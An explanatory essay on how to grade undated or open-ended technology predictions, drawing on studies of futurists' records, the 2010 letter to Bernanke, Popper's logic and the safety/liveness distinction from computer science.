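# Assigning deadlines to undated and open-ended technology predictions

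## What an undated prediction is and what a grader needs

An undated prediction is a claim about the future that gives no calendar date or number of years, such as "electric cars will soon outsell petrol cars" or "people will one day live on Mars". Such claims are common in speeches, newspaper columns and scientists' writing about their own fields. They are hard to grade years later because the grader has to decide how long the prediction should have been given to come true.

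A grader is the person who judges, after the fact, whether a prediction came true. Graders may be historians of technology, psychologists who study expert judgement, journalists looking back on a boom or a scare, or researchers who collect old forecasts about artificial intelligence. Most of them cannot ask the speaker what "soon" meant, so they choose a reading, and that choice can change whether the prediction counts as a success or a failure.

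### Four facts and four verdicts

A grader needs to know what was supposed to happen (the event), when the speaker predicted it (the statement date), how long the prediction had to come true (the horizon), and when the event took place (the fulfilment date). The deadline is the statement date plus the horizon, and a prediction still unfulfilled after that date counts as false. If the speaker gave no deadline and the grader works one out from the wording or context, it is called an implied deadline.

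With those in hand, the grader can return one of four verdicts:

- **Correct**: the event happened on or before the deadline.
- **False**: the deadline passed and the event had not happened.
- **Open**: the event has not happened, but the deadline has not passed either.
- **Excluded**: the grader holds that nobody can judge the claim, and leaves it out of the count.

The prediction is correct when *f* ≤ *s* + *h*, where *s* is the statement date, *h* the horizon and *f* the fulfilment date. A grade of "false" is final, even if the event happens after the deadline. A later grader may replace a grade of "open". "Excluded" is a judgement about the sentence itself, so later events do not change it.

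The predicted event can be as unclear as the date. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share". Potter (2019), in *Models only get you so far*, a speech to Federal Reserve researchers, observed that whether Ballmer was accurate depends on how one quantifies "no chance" and "significant market share". Ballmer also gave no time limit, so a grader would have to choose which year's sales figures to use.

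### How much a time phrase fixes

Phrases about time differ in how much of this work they leave to the grader.

| Wording | What it fixes | What the grader must add |
|---|---|---|
| "by 2000" | the deadline | only a convention on whether the year 2000 itself counts |
| "within 25 years" | the horizon | the statement date |
| "within a generation", "in our lifetime" | a rough span on the scale of a human life | a number of years and, for "our", a choice of whose life |
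| "soon" | only that the wait is short | a view of what "short" means for this kind of event |
| "eventually", "one day" | no limit | a deadline, if the claim is ever to count as false |
| "never" | no limit | an end date, if the claim is ever to count as correct |

The first two rows are dated predictions and the rest are undated. Among the undated ones, "eventually" and "one day" are open-ended, meaning they set no time limit. Many predictions have no time phrase, just the word "will", and these are open-ended too.

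The bottom two rows cover predictions that something will eventually happen and predictions that it never will. If it happens, the first kind is right and the second is wrong. Until then both stay open, no matter how long the grader waits. So a grader who takes "eventually" and "never" literally will record only successes for the optimists and only failures for the sceptics, however well either group understood the technology.

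### One claim under four readings

In an invented example, a writer says in 1970 that cheap video calls will be common "within a generation". They become common in 2005, 35 years later. The prediction is correct only if the grader sets a horizon of at least 35 years.

One grader takes a generation to be 25 years, roughly the gap between parents and children. The deadline is then 1995 and the prediction is false. Another grader allows 40 years, which moves the deadline to 2010, and the prediction is correct with five years to spare. Had the writer said "eventually", it would have been correct as well. A stricter grader, who accepts only claims with a date in them, excludes it. The verdict also depends on when the grader looks:

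| Reading | Deadline | Verdict in 1990 | Verdict in 2000 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generation is 25 years | 1995 | open | false | false |
| A generation is 40 years | 2010 | open | open | correct |
| "Eventually" instead | none | open | open | correct |
| No date, no verdict | none | excluded | excluded | excluded |

In 1990 the first two graders' choice of deadline did not affect their grades, because neither deadline had passed. By 2026 the grade depends on that choice. A grader who already knows that video calls arrived in 2005 also knows which deadline would make the prediction correct, so it is safer to set the deadline before looking up the fulfilment date.

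Even the year 2005 is debatable, because "cheap" and "common" are matters of degree. A grader who counts video calls as common only once most households have them might put the fulfilment date at 2012, and the prediction would then fail on the generous 40-year reading too.

### What happens with real forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser ran into these difficulties on a larger scale. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that forecasts the results of its own grants, and he wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, so he looked at old ones. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that the attempt mostly failed. He found a few studies that had checked large collections of long-range forecasts, but all had serious limitations. He considered grading some past exercises himself and decided that the results would not justify the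 effort. The first reason he lists is that forecasters often state long-range forecasts too imprecisely to be judged.

One of Muehlhauser's examples is a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" for information retrieval would be in use between 1971 and 1991. What we now call the internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, and he notes that the forecast might count as true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast, "Reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988," gives no accuracy score that would count as reliable. For contrast, he cites a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which a grader can check against a measurement.

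Both of the vague forecasts include dates, as do the three others on Muehlhauser's list of imprecise forecasts. His list is therefore strictly evidence about vague events rather than missing deadlines, and he doesn't estimate how often the problem arises. But a vague event also makes the timing unclear, because the date of fulfilment can slide by decades. A forecast with no deadline has the same weakness, and it also lacks a date by which it must come true. The examples come from documents that Muehlhauser chose, as far as he could, for their substantial effort and serious audience.

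That collection belongs to Mullins (2018), a follow-up study that Open Philanthropy commissioned. Mullins in effect read every forecast as a claim about timing, of the form "event X will first occur in approximately year Y", but some forecasts don't fit that form. A forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space ground stations in California, Spain and Australia would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the forecast was marked incorrect, with an error of 13 years, although its author had apparently meant only to describe the state of things in 1985. Another forecast held that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000. That claim has no fulfilment date because it doesn't predict an event. Many forecasts of this negative or no-change kind received a timing error of zero, as if they had predicted an event to the exact year. A grader therefore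 has to decide whether a forecast predicts a first occurrence at all before asking when it was due.

Fulfilment dates can be hard to establish even when a prediction is well worded. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, Mullins found two sources of population figures. The two disagreed substantially, and one covered only people aged 15 and over.

Forecasters can spare the grader most of this work, but only if they act when they make the prediction. In his long-running study of political experts, published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked questions with set horizons, most often 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 years, and listed the possible answers in advance. Muehlhauser describes another method, the "human judge", in which the forecaster leaves the wording loose but names the people who will later decide. The forecasting site Metaculus used this method for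 a question about whether two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named judges were to settle the question, with three physicists as backup if they disagreed.

### The letter to Ben Bernanke

The best-known modern dispute over a missing date comes from economics. On 15 November 2010, a group of economists, investors and writers published an open letter to Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Fed was planning to buy bonds on a large scale to hold interest rates down, and the signatories wanted it to stop. They wrote that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". The full text, in the Manhattan Institute's *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke*, is four paragraphs long and gives no timing for the inflation, not even "soon".

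Four years later, inflation was muted and unemployment had fallen from 9.8 to 6.1 percent. Bloomberg News' *Fed Critics Say '10 Letter Warning Inflation Still Right* (2014) reported interviews with nine of the 23 signatories. All who commented stood by the letter, but for different reasons. John Taylor, a Stanford economist, listed the dangers in the letter, including the risk of inflation, and said that "all have happened". James Grant, who publishes a newsletter on interest rates, said there was plenty of inflation on Wall Street, though not at the checkout counter. Both marked the letter correct, though Grant relied partly on a new definition of the event. The historian Niall Ferguson marked it open. He pointed to an earlier blog post in which he had told readers to note the word "risk" and "the absence of a date". Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office,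 said, "The clever thing forecasters do is never give a number and a date." He then predicted that core inflation would go above 2 percent, but said he did not know when.

*Every Institution Has Economists, Nobody Has Answers* (2026), a RealClearMarkets opinion piece on the failures of economic forecasters, notes that headline consumer inflation in the United States had reached 9.1 percent by June 2022. That was eleven years and seven months after the letter. A grader who allows five years marks the warning false, while one who allows fifteen can mark it correct. The 2022 price rises may not be what the signatories had in mind, since their warning was about the effects of one bond-buying programme. The RealClearMarkets piece attributes the rises to broken supply chains and says they were not inflation in the proper sense. Still, because the letter gives no date, nobody can rule out the later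 episode on timing alone.

In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner use the letter as an example of a forecast that looks easy to score but isn't. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib (2015), they call a forecast without a time frame "absurd". They explain that sensible people still make such forecasts, usually without dishonesty, because speakers and listeners share a rough sense of the period they mean and nobody notices that the date is missing. As the years pass, memories fade and people dispute a time frame that once seemed obvious.

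Tetlock has also given a less charitable account. In a class for Edge (2015), he said that high-status pundits have mastered appearing to take a risk without taking one, by making dramatic statements that specify no conditions, time frame or likelihood. On Bloomberg Radio, when the host read out a line about experts who insist that they were "just off on timing", Tetlock answered that a pundit has to have some escape clauses. Notes on the book in Scattered Thoughts' *Why are some experts good at making predictions* (2016) give the example of somebody who predicts that unemployment will go down after a stimulus and can then spend years saying "any minute now".

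If the speaker and audience shared a rough time frame, a grader may be able to recover the deadline from the surrounding text and the debates of the day. If the speaker left the date out on purpose, there may be no deadline to recover, and any date the grader assigns is the grader's own invention. A grader can rarely tell which case applies from the wording of the prediction alone.

Graders have handled undated predictions in three broad ways. Some set no deadline and either leave the claim open until the event happens or exclude it. Others infer a deadline from the wording and context, and hold the speaker to it. Still others grade the claim against several deadlines and report how the verdict changes.

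## Leaving undated predictions open or out of the count

The most cautious way to grade a prediction with no deadline is to not assign one. The grader can leave "People will one day live on Mars" open until somebody lives there, or drop it from the count. Either way, the grader adds nothing to what the speaker said, but the hit rate still changes, sometimes by a lot.

### What waiting can settle

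Suppose that in 1950 an optimist predicts that a machine will eventually translate novels as well as a good human translator, and a sceptic predicts that no machine ever will. Forty years of poor machine translation would leave both predictions open, because a machine that good could still appear the next year.

The philosopher Karl Popper worked out the logic behind this for scientific statements, rather than forecasts, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, published in German in 1934. He called a statement strictly existential if it says that something exists without restricting where or when, as in "There is a white raven." Finding a white raven verifies the statement, but no failed search refutes it, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. Its negation, "No raven is white," is strictly universal. One white raven refutes it, but no number of black ones can verify it.

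"X will happen eventually" means that X will have happened by some future year, and "X will never happen" means that there is no such year. Future years have no end, so no observer can finish checking them all.

Popper used refutability to separate empirical science from other kinds of statement, and a bare prediction that something will "eventually" happen can't be refuted. But he made allowance for existence claims that come with a theory. His example was hafnium, element 72, which chemists searched for in vain until they could work out its expected properties from Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Experiments could have refuted that theory, though not the bare claim that element 72 exists. Some forecasts also come with a theory that can be tested. If somebody says that solar power will eventually undercut coal because panel prices fall by a fifth whenever total output doubles, a grader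 can check the prices long before anyone can settle whether solar will eventually undercut coal.

Events can settle a few open-ended predictions without a deadline. In the late 1960s Pan American World Airways kept a waiting list for passenger flights to the Moon. A prediction that Pan Am would one day fly there would have become false in 1991, when the airline collapsed. A prediction that something won't happen can be settled as true in the same way. In 2020 the annual State of AI Report, a survey of the field from the investment firm Air Street Capital, included a forecast, with no date in its wording, that the chip maker NVIDIA "does not end up completing" its purchase of the chip designer Arm. The companies abandoned the deal in February 2022, and the forecast is now marked correct on the survey's public scorecard. Most predictions about technology don't depend on one company or one deal,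 so events seldom settle them this clearly.

A deadline removes the difficulty for both optimists' and sceptics' predictions because it limits the number of years the grader has to check. Once the deadline has passed, the grader has checked every year since the statement date.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "X will happen eventually" | X happens | no amount of waiting |
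| "X will never happen" | no amount of waiting | X happens |
| "X will happen by the end of 2040" | X happens in time | 2040 ends without X |
| "X will not happen before the end of 2040" | 2040 ends without X | X happens in time |

In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 1 January 2020. Britain left on 31 January 2020, so Caplan won by a month. If he had bet that no large country would ever leave, he could never have won, and he would have lost on the day Britain left.

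### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to prove things about programs that never stop. An operating system, for example, runs many processes at once and has no final answer to check. In 1977 Leslie Lamport divided the claims to be proved about such programs into two groups. A safety property guarantees that nothing bad happens, for instance that two processes never use the same protected piece of memory at once. A liveness property guarantees that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request gets an answer.

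Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the liveness half of this exact and set it beside a definition of safety. They treat one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, namely the runs that satisfy it. The definitions then turn on what an observer can conclude from a finite opening stretch of a run:

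- **Safety**: whenever a run violates the property, there is some point in the run after which no continuation could satisfy it.
- **Liveness**: every finite opening stretch, whatever has happened in it, has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

A violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone, whereas a liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of events.

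For predictions, the state of the world in each year takes the place of the state of the program, and the opening stretch is history up to the day the grader looks. "No machine will ever translate a novel well" is a safety property, and its "bad thing" is the arrival of such a machine. "A machine will eventually do it" is a liveness property, so it can never be refuted by what has happened so far. Adding a date makes it refutable. "A machine will do it by 2040" is a safety property by these definitions, because its bad thing is reaching the end of 2040 without such a machine, which happens at an identifiable moment.

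The good thing in a liveness property can be something that must keep happening, as in the paper's example of a guarantee that a process makes progress infinitely often. A matching forecast would be "every speed record for computers will eventually fall". A grader who takes that literally can neither confirm nor refute it. Even if the record fell every year for a century, the forecast would stay open because the latest record would still be standing. This makes it harder to grade than "people will one day live on Mars", which a single colony could confirm.

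Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. This is useful to graders because many real predictions combine the two. "Human-level AI will come, but not before 2100" combines a refutable claim (no such machine before 2100) with an open-ended one (such a machine at some time). If the machine arrives in 2060, the whole prediction is false. If 2100 comes without it, the first claim is true and the second is still open. A grader who excludes the whole prediction because the arrival has no deadline also excludes a dated claim that could be graded.

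The analogy is limited because a programmer can often prove a liveness property by reasoning about the code, without waiting for anything to happen. A grader can't prove a technology prediction that way and can only look at what has happened so far.

### What graders have done

Most large studies of old predictions include only claims that have a date. Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, did this in 2022 when it graded predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. It used only nonfiction, collecting 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction output. Staff searched the files by pattern-matching and by eye, and contractors helped score the hundreds of predictions that turned up. A prediction had to be fairly precise and have a date on which somebody could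 resolve it, and most of the writing did not meet this standard. Mullins's long-range study at Bryce Space and Technology also required a year for every forecast.

Even the predictions that Arb included were usually vague, and almost none named a year, a technology and a measure that the technology would reach. Of those the graders could settle, Asimov and Clarke each got about half right, and Heinlein got closer to 35 percent. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that the writers weren't great "but weren't terrible either". That verdict covers their dated and fairly precise predictions, and may or may not hold for everything else they wrote about the future.

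Dan Luu, a programmer and essayist, graded a different group in the same year. He wanted to learn which ways of predicting had worked, so he took people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of picking them for being right. He read each prediction strictly, as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was right on 4 of the 59 predictions Luu was willing to rate, or 7 percent. The business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent, and the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 percent on the part of his book that Luu read. Nobody on the list had done well, so Luu added some people he remembered as good predictors, and he warned that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison.

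Several people on Luu's list have no usable score, for different reasons that are easy to confuse. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space colonies, wrote a book in 1980 about the world of 2081, so his main predictions are not due yet. Neither is most of what the designer Jacque Fresco wrote in 1969 about "the 21st century", if he is given the whole century. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, made predictions that were too vague to score, and more time will not change that. Luu also left out the many sentences in which Kaku said that something "may" happen, because such a sentence is true whether or not the thing happens.

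The Microsoft memos are the clearest case of exclusion over timing alone. Bill Gates, Nathan Myhrvold and other executives wrote them to one another in the 1990s about the future of computing, and they became public through the legal case against the company. The executives foresaw that the web browser would become a platform for other software, as Windows was, and a bigger one than any operating system. Luu thought the memos were uncannily accurate. He rated them roughly level with the software engineer Steve Yegge's 2004 predictions, which he scored at seven or eight out of nine on a generous reading, and found them more impressive because they were more ambitious. But he did not give them a percentage because they contain no concrete predictions with timelines. They are therefore missing from any comparison based only on his percentages, which include 7% for Kurzweil.

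An older study, Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), kept unfinished predictions in the count. It compared predictions Americans made in those years with what had happened since, and found that overall, less than half "have been fulfilled or are in the process of fulfilment". Because this figure includes predictions that only seemed to be on their way to coming true, the share that had already come true must also be below half. The figure therefore supports pessimism about forecasters, but it is weaker evidence for optimism because it doesn't show how many predictions had actually come true.

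Calling a prediction "in the process of fulfilment" also predicts that it will be fulfilled. In 1976, when Concorde had just entered service, a reviewer might have put supersonic passenger travel in that category. By the end of 2003 Concorde had stopped flying and nothing had replaced it. Progress can reverse even after decades, so a grader who gives credit early has to be ready to withdraw it.

Open predictions cause much less trouble when they are all due soon. The State of AI Report's scorecard shows a hit rate of 53 percent on 59 forecasts graded since 2018, which works out to 31 hits, and lists ten more as open for 2026. If all ten fail, the rate will drop to 45 percent (31 of 69), and if all ten succeed, it will rise to 59 percent (41 of 69). Leaving them out for now does no harm because failures and successes alike will be counted when the year is over, whereas an undated prediction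 is counted only if it comes true.

### One hundred predictions and four hit rates

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a grader has collected 100 predictions. Fifty have deadlines that have passed, and 20 of these came true in time while 30 did not. The other 50 are undated predictions that something will happen. So far, 15 of these have come true and 35 have not.

| Treatment of the 50 undated predictions | Correct | Counted | Hit rate |
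|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all 50 | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Count the 15 that have happened, leave out the other 35 | 35 | 65 | 54% |
| Count the 35 unfulfilled ones as false | 35 | 100 | 35% |
| Assume that the 35 will all come true | 70 | 100 | 70% |

The same speakers were right about a third of the time or more than two thirds of the time, depending on how their undated predictions are counted, even though nobody disagrees about the facts.

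Each row contains an assumption about the 35 predictions that are still open. If a share *p* of them eventually comes true, the final hit rate will be 35 + 35*p* percent. It must therefore lie between the 35 percent in the table, where *p* is zero, and the 70 percent, where *p* is one.

The 54 percent is the final rate only if *p* is also 54 percent. It looks more neutral because the grader seems to count only what is known, but the grader has assumed that the waiting predictions will do as well as the settled ones. That assumption is generous, because the settled group includes every undated prediction that has already succeeded and no undated failures. Predictions that have not come true after a long wait are, if anything, likely to be the harder ones.

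Excluding every undated claim gives a success rate of 40 percent. This rate is exact for the dated claims, but it matches the final rate for all 100 claims only if 20 of the 50 undated ones succeed. Fifteen already have, so applying the 40 percent to all 100 assumes that only five of the remaining 35 ever will. A grader who applies it only to the dated claims doesn't need that assumption.

Time also affects the rows differently. If ten more of the waiting predictions come true over the next twenty years, the rate with all undated claims excluded stays at 40 percent, and the rate on the most hopeful assumption stays at 70 percent. The rate on settled claims rises from 54 to 60 percent (45 of 75), even though the forecasters have not improved. This rate can never fall, because claims leave the waiting group only by coming true.

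The row that counts unfulfilled claims as false also rises, from 35 to 45 percent, because ten predictions that the grader had marked false have turned out correct. This row has a different fault, because a verdict of "false" is supposed to be final and can't be without a deadline. The grader has recorded only that the predictions had not come true by a given date, which may be useful to know but is a poor basis for saying that the speaker was wrong.

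### Why the sceptic does worse

All fifty undated predictions in the example said that something would happen. The distortion grows when some speakers say "eventually" and others say "never".

Suppose an optimist and a sceptic in 1950 judged the same twenty inventions, and the optimist said "eventually" to all of them while the sceptic said "never". Thirty years later, eight of the inventions exist. A grader who counts only settled claims gives the optimist eight out of eight and the sceptic zero out of eight. If both had given every prediction a thirty-year deadline, the optimist would have scored eight out of twenty and the sceptic twelve out of twenty. Counting only settled claims therefore gives the lower score to the sceptic, who had the better sense of what the next thirty years would bring.

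Being careful does not help the sceptic either. Suppose a third writer said "never" about only five inventions, all of which are in fact impossible. That writer is right about all five but gets no score, because none of the claims will ever settle. Someone who says "eventually" about every idea in a science-fiction magazine, however, will keep a perfect record for life, as long as at least one of the ideas works out.

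Counting every open claim as false would not help. The optimist would fall to eight out of twenty, which is reasonable after thirty years, but the sceptic would still have nothing, because twelve "never" claims that have held for those thirty years would be marked false for not yet having held forever. A grader who wants to treat the two alike has to use the review date as the deadline for both, marking an "eventually" that has not happened by then as wrong and a "never" that has held until then as right.

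Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of a continuing status quo and predictions of change. To make that comparison, a grader has to count some predictions of no change as accurate, which means holding them to an end date, either the speaker's or one the grader chooses. If graders settled "never" claims only when they failed, every settled claim of that kind would count against the sceptics.

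Lists of famous bad predictions are full of claims by experts that something could not be done. Steve Ballmer's remark about the iPhone appears on many of them. This may be partly because experts are too conservative, but the lists can't establish that because they leave out the undated denials that have held up so far. The same caution applies to recent claims that language models will never manage some task.

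### Whether to exclude

The best argument for excluding undated predictions is that it keeps the grader's opinions out of the verdict. A grader who gives "one day" a deadline of fifty years and then marks the prediction false has refuted a claim the speaker never made. The speaker can fairly object, as Niall Ferguson did when he pointed out that the letter to Ben Bernanke gave no date, but could not do so if the prediction had named the year 2000.

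Graders still have to judge which predictions to admit, and careful people disagree. Luu looked through the predictions that Arb had marked as unambiguously right and found several that he would not have scored at all. One was a string of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting, and another included the words "may well". Small differences like these can affect the results. Luu noted that admitting three more arguably gradable claims would raise his figure for Kurzweil from 4 correct out of 59 (7 percent) to 7 out of 62 (11 percent).

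A grader can limit this problem by writing down beforehand the rule for which predictions count, and by publishing the whole list, including the predictions the rule excluded. Arb released its spreadsheets and offered five dollars for every cell it changed because of a reader's correction. The grader still has to make judgements, but other people can redo them when the rule and list are public. Most readers can't do that with a deadline the grader never wrote down.

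A more serious objection is that dated predictions are not a random sample of what people predict. Forecasters tend to name a year when they have a trend to extend, when someone asks for one, or when they feel sure. Caplan, by his own tally, has won all 23 of his settled bets, all on precise terms, largely by waiting for other people to say something rash and taking the safe side. That record is weak evidence of how he would do if he had to describe the world thirty years ahead.

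It is hard to know which way excluding undated predictions biases the results. In Luu's group, it removed the Microsoft memos, which Luu admired, and most of Toffler's predictions. In Luu's view, Toffler tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop. Leaving out the memos makes the group look worse than it was, while leaving out Toffler's predictions makes it look better. With so few cases, there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

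Exclusion can also leave almost nothing to count. Luu found only one concrete prediction in the part of *Megatrends* that he read, and it was wrong. On a strict count, Naisbitt's hit rate is 0 percent, with an enormous margin of error. Yet Luu thought Naisbitt had a better general sense of where things were headed than nearly all the other futurists on the list. It would be better to report "one prediction, wrong" without a percentage, but that means giving up on grading Naisbitt, and many of the most influential books about the future are like his.

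The remaining complaint is that if graders always drop undated claims, pundits who care about their reputation will learn to leave out dates. Tetlock's account of high-status pundits suggests that some already have. Kurzweil attached years to his predictions and scored 7 percent, while Toffler mostly did not and has no score. The usual reply is that having no record should itself count against a pundit, and that graders can show this by reporting the share of excluded claims next to the hit rate. In the invented example, the report would read "40 percent of 50 dated predictions correct, 50 undated predictions excluded", which shows that half of the predictions could not be checked. This works only if the two numbers are reported together, and newspaper summaries rarely include the second.

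The grader must decide how to treat undated predictions by their wording, not their outcome. A phrase like "one day" that is too vague to count against a speaker is also too vague to count in the speaker's favour. A grader who keeps each "eventually" that has come true, because nobody disputes it, and drops the rest, because they cannot be judged, gets the result in the 54 percent row of the table.

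Blanket exclusion is unnecessary for less open-ended phrases such as "soon", "within a generation" and "in our lifetime", which place some limit on when the prediction must come true. Muehlhauser points out that an imprecise forecast can still be true or false when every reasonable interpretation of it gives the same answer. He was discussing vague events, but the test also works for vague timing. If an engineer said in 1900 that household airships were coming "soon", the claim is false on any reasonable reading of "soon", so a grader can mark it false without setting an exact deadline. The test doesn't help with "eventually", because no reasonable reading of that word sets a date that has passed.

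## Inferring a deadline from wording and context

The household airships are an easy case because more than a century has passed since 1900. If someone said in 2010 that a technology was coming "soon" or "in our lifetime", the grader may have to choose between a deadline that has passed and one that hasn't. Evidence about what the speaker meant makes the choice less arbitrary, though some kinds of evidence are more reliable than others.

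The best evidence for a deadline is the speaker's own definition of the time phrase, followed by dated claims in the same text, the period that the book or chapter covers, and the trend the speaker was extending. The ordinary meaning of the phrase is the weakest evidence because it reflects how people in general talk, and this speaker may have talked differently. A grader can work down this list until something gives a usable date, then check that date against the weaker evidence.

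### The speaker's own words

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, posted a list of predictions about self-driving cars, artificial intelligence and spaceflight, which he planned to grade every year until 2050. He labelled some of them "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", and defined this as not until after 31 December 2049, so a grader doesn't have to guess how long he expected to live. He gave this label to regular service between two cities by Hyperloop, a proposed system of passenger pods in low-pressure tubes. That prediction is wrong if such a service opens by the end of 2049.

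Brooks had just turned 63. American men of that age live about another 20 years on average, so a grader without his definition might have put the end of "my lifetime" at about 2037. His own date is about twelve years later, when he would be 95. The later date makes his prediction harder to fulfil, because he was predicting that something would not happen. For example, a Hyperloop service that opened in 2040 would make him wrong by his own definition but not by the grader's estimate.

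Brooks also described 31 December 2049 as the last day of the first half of the century, and a reader objected that the half-century ends a year later. Because Brooks wrote out the date, a grader can ignore that argument.

Two more of his labels are "BY", which sets a deadline, and "NET" ("no earlier than"), which sets only the earliest date. He predicted that a private company would next fly test pilots or engineers on a suborbital flight by 2018, and Virgin Galactic did so on 13 December of that year. Brooks also wrote that any American with enough money would be able to buy a flying car no earlier than 2036, and added that there was a real possibility of this not happening at all by 2050. He is right if nobody can buy one before 2036, even if nobody ever can. A grader who took 2036 as the expected date of arrival would mistakenly mark him wrong if flying cars weren't on sale by then. Some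 predictions have both dates. He expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, so he would be wrong if they became available before 2030 or after 2040.

Some speakers later restate a prediction more clearly. The restatement is good evidence of the original deadline if the speaker made it before the earliest reasonable deadline had passed. After that, it may just move the deadline. Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* opened with a warning of mass famines in the 1970s, which he changed to "1970s and 1980s" in a later edition. Ray Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016 he was predicting this for 2029, 18 years after his original deadline. These changes are easy to see because both men had dated their original claims. If Ehrlich had originally written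 "soon", his revision would have looked like a clarification. It is safest to treat a late restatement as a new prediction with its own statement date.

A speaker's habits can also help. If an engineer has called several projects "close" when each was due in about three years, three years is a fair reading the next time. An experiment in *Semantic-Pragmatic Adaptation to Variable Use of Temporal Expressions* (Cao and Schuster, 2025) suggests that listeners make this kind of adjustment quickly. The researchers first established that British speakers might describe a 30-minute wait in an airport queue as either "for a bit" or "for a while". They then played recordings of a man in such a queue to 60 people. Half heard him say "for a bit" when the sign showed 30 minutes, and half heard "for a while". Afterwards, each group expected him to keep using the phrase it had heard. The average wait also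 differed between the groups, which might explain part of the result, and the experiment tested descriptions of minutes in a queue rather than decades of research. Still, it supports putting a speaker's own usage above the ordinary meaning.

### Dates and periods elsewhere in the text

A dated claim can limit the deadline for an undated one in the same text if one event must precede the other. Gerard O'Neill expected many space colonies to exist by 2010 "or thereabouts". If he had also written that cheap launch vehicles were coming "soon", a grader could set 2010 as the latest deadline for them, because nobody could build the colonies without a way of getting there. If he had written that the colonies would "soon" be electing their own governments, a grader could hardly set the deadline for that claim before 2010.

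The grader has to check what the date in the text applies to. In 1969 Jacque Fresco wrote that if the United States applied everything it knew about automation, it could probably achieve a society run by computers, with a large guaranteed income for everybody, in ten years. But he added that it probably wouldn't happen so quickly. The year 1979 is therefore the earliest date he thought possible, and it would be unfair to use it as a deadline.

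If no single claim helps to date a prediction, the order of the predictions in the book may. Kurzweil predicted telephones that translate between languages for the "early 2000s". Because this entry comes before 2010 in his chronology, Luu concluded that the telephones were due well before 2010 "unless the book is very poorly organized", and marked the prediction false. The order matters even more for the prediction that computers would dominate the classroom in the "early 21st century", a phrase that could easily stretch to 2030 on its own. That entry also comes before 2010, so Luu held it to the earlier date. His reading is reasonable, but he was working from Wikipedia's summary of the predictions, and a careful grader would check the order in the book itself.

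Fresco's predictions for "the 21st century" are harder to date. Read literally, the phrase sets a deadline of 2100. Luu argued that the predictions could already count as due, because the book contrasts the twentieth century sharply with the twenty-first and doesn't mention a long transition. By that argument, the changes should have been visible soon after 2000. But the foreword refers to the world "of a hundred years from now", which would be about 2069. This is the most specific evidence of the three, though whoever wrote the foreword may have wanted a round number. A grader could reasonably record 2069 as the best estimate, 2100 as the latest date, and Luu's reading as the strictest.

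### The trend the speaker was extending

When a prediction rests on a rate of change, the grader can calculate when the predicted level was due. If a quantity doubles every *D* years and has to grow *k*-fold, the horizon is *D* × log₂ *k*. Alvin Toffler wrote in 1970 that economic output was doubling every 15 years. If he had said that people would one day own sixteen times as much as they did then, that would have taken four doublings, or 60 years, for a deadline of 2030.

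The grader should use the rate of progress the speaker assumed, even if it was wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year. According to Luu, the American figure was closer to 0.2 years. Suppose a follower of Kurzweil had written in 2001 that the average American would one day live to 100. Life expectancy was then about 77, so it had 23 years to gain. That would take 46 years at Kurzweil's rate, for a deadline of 2047, and 115 years at Luu's, for a deadline of 2116. The later date is a better forecast, but the follower expected the earlier one, and using the later date would excuse the mistake that made the prediction too optimistic.

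This evidence ranks below dates in the text because people often mention a trend without meaning to tie their prediction to it. A small change in the rate also moves the deadline a long way. If Toffler's doubling time were 20 years instead of 15, the sixteenfold increase would be due in 2050.

### How long a generation is

If the speaker doesn't clarify a phrase, the grader has to rely on its usual meaning. "Within a generation" is the easiest to convert to years, because geneticists have estimated the average age at which people have children. In *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023) estimated this from the kinds of mutation in modern genomes, since older parents pass on a different mix of mutations from younger ones. Their average was 26.9 years, with 30.7 for fathers and 23.2 for mothers. Their method assumes that changes in parents'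 ages explain the changes in the mix. *Limited role of generation time changes*, published the same year, disputes this assumption.

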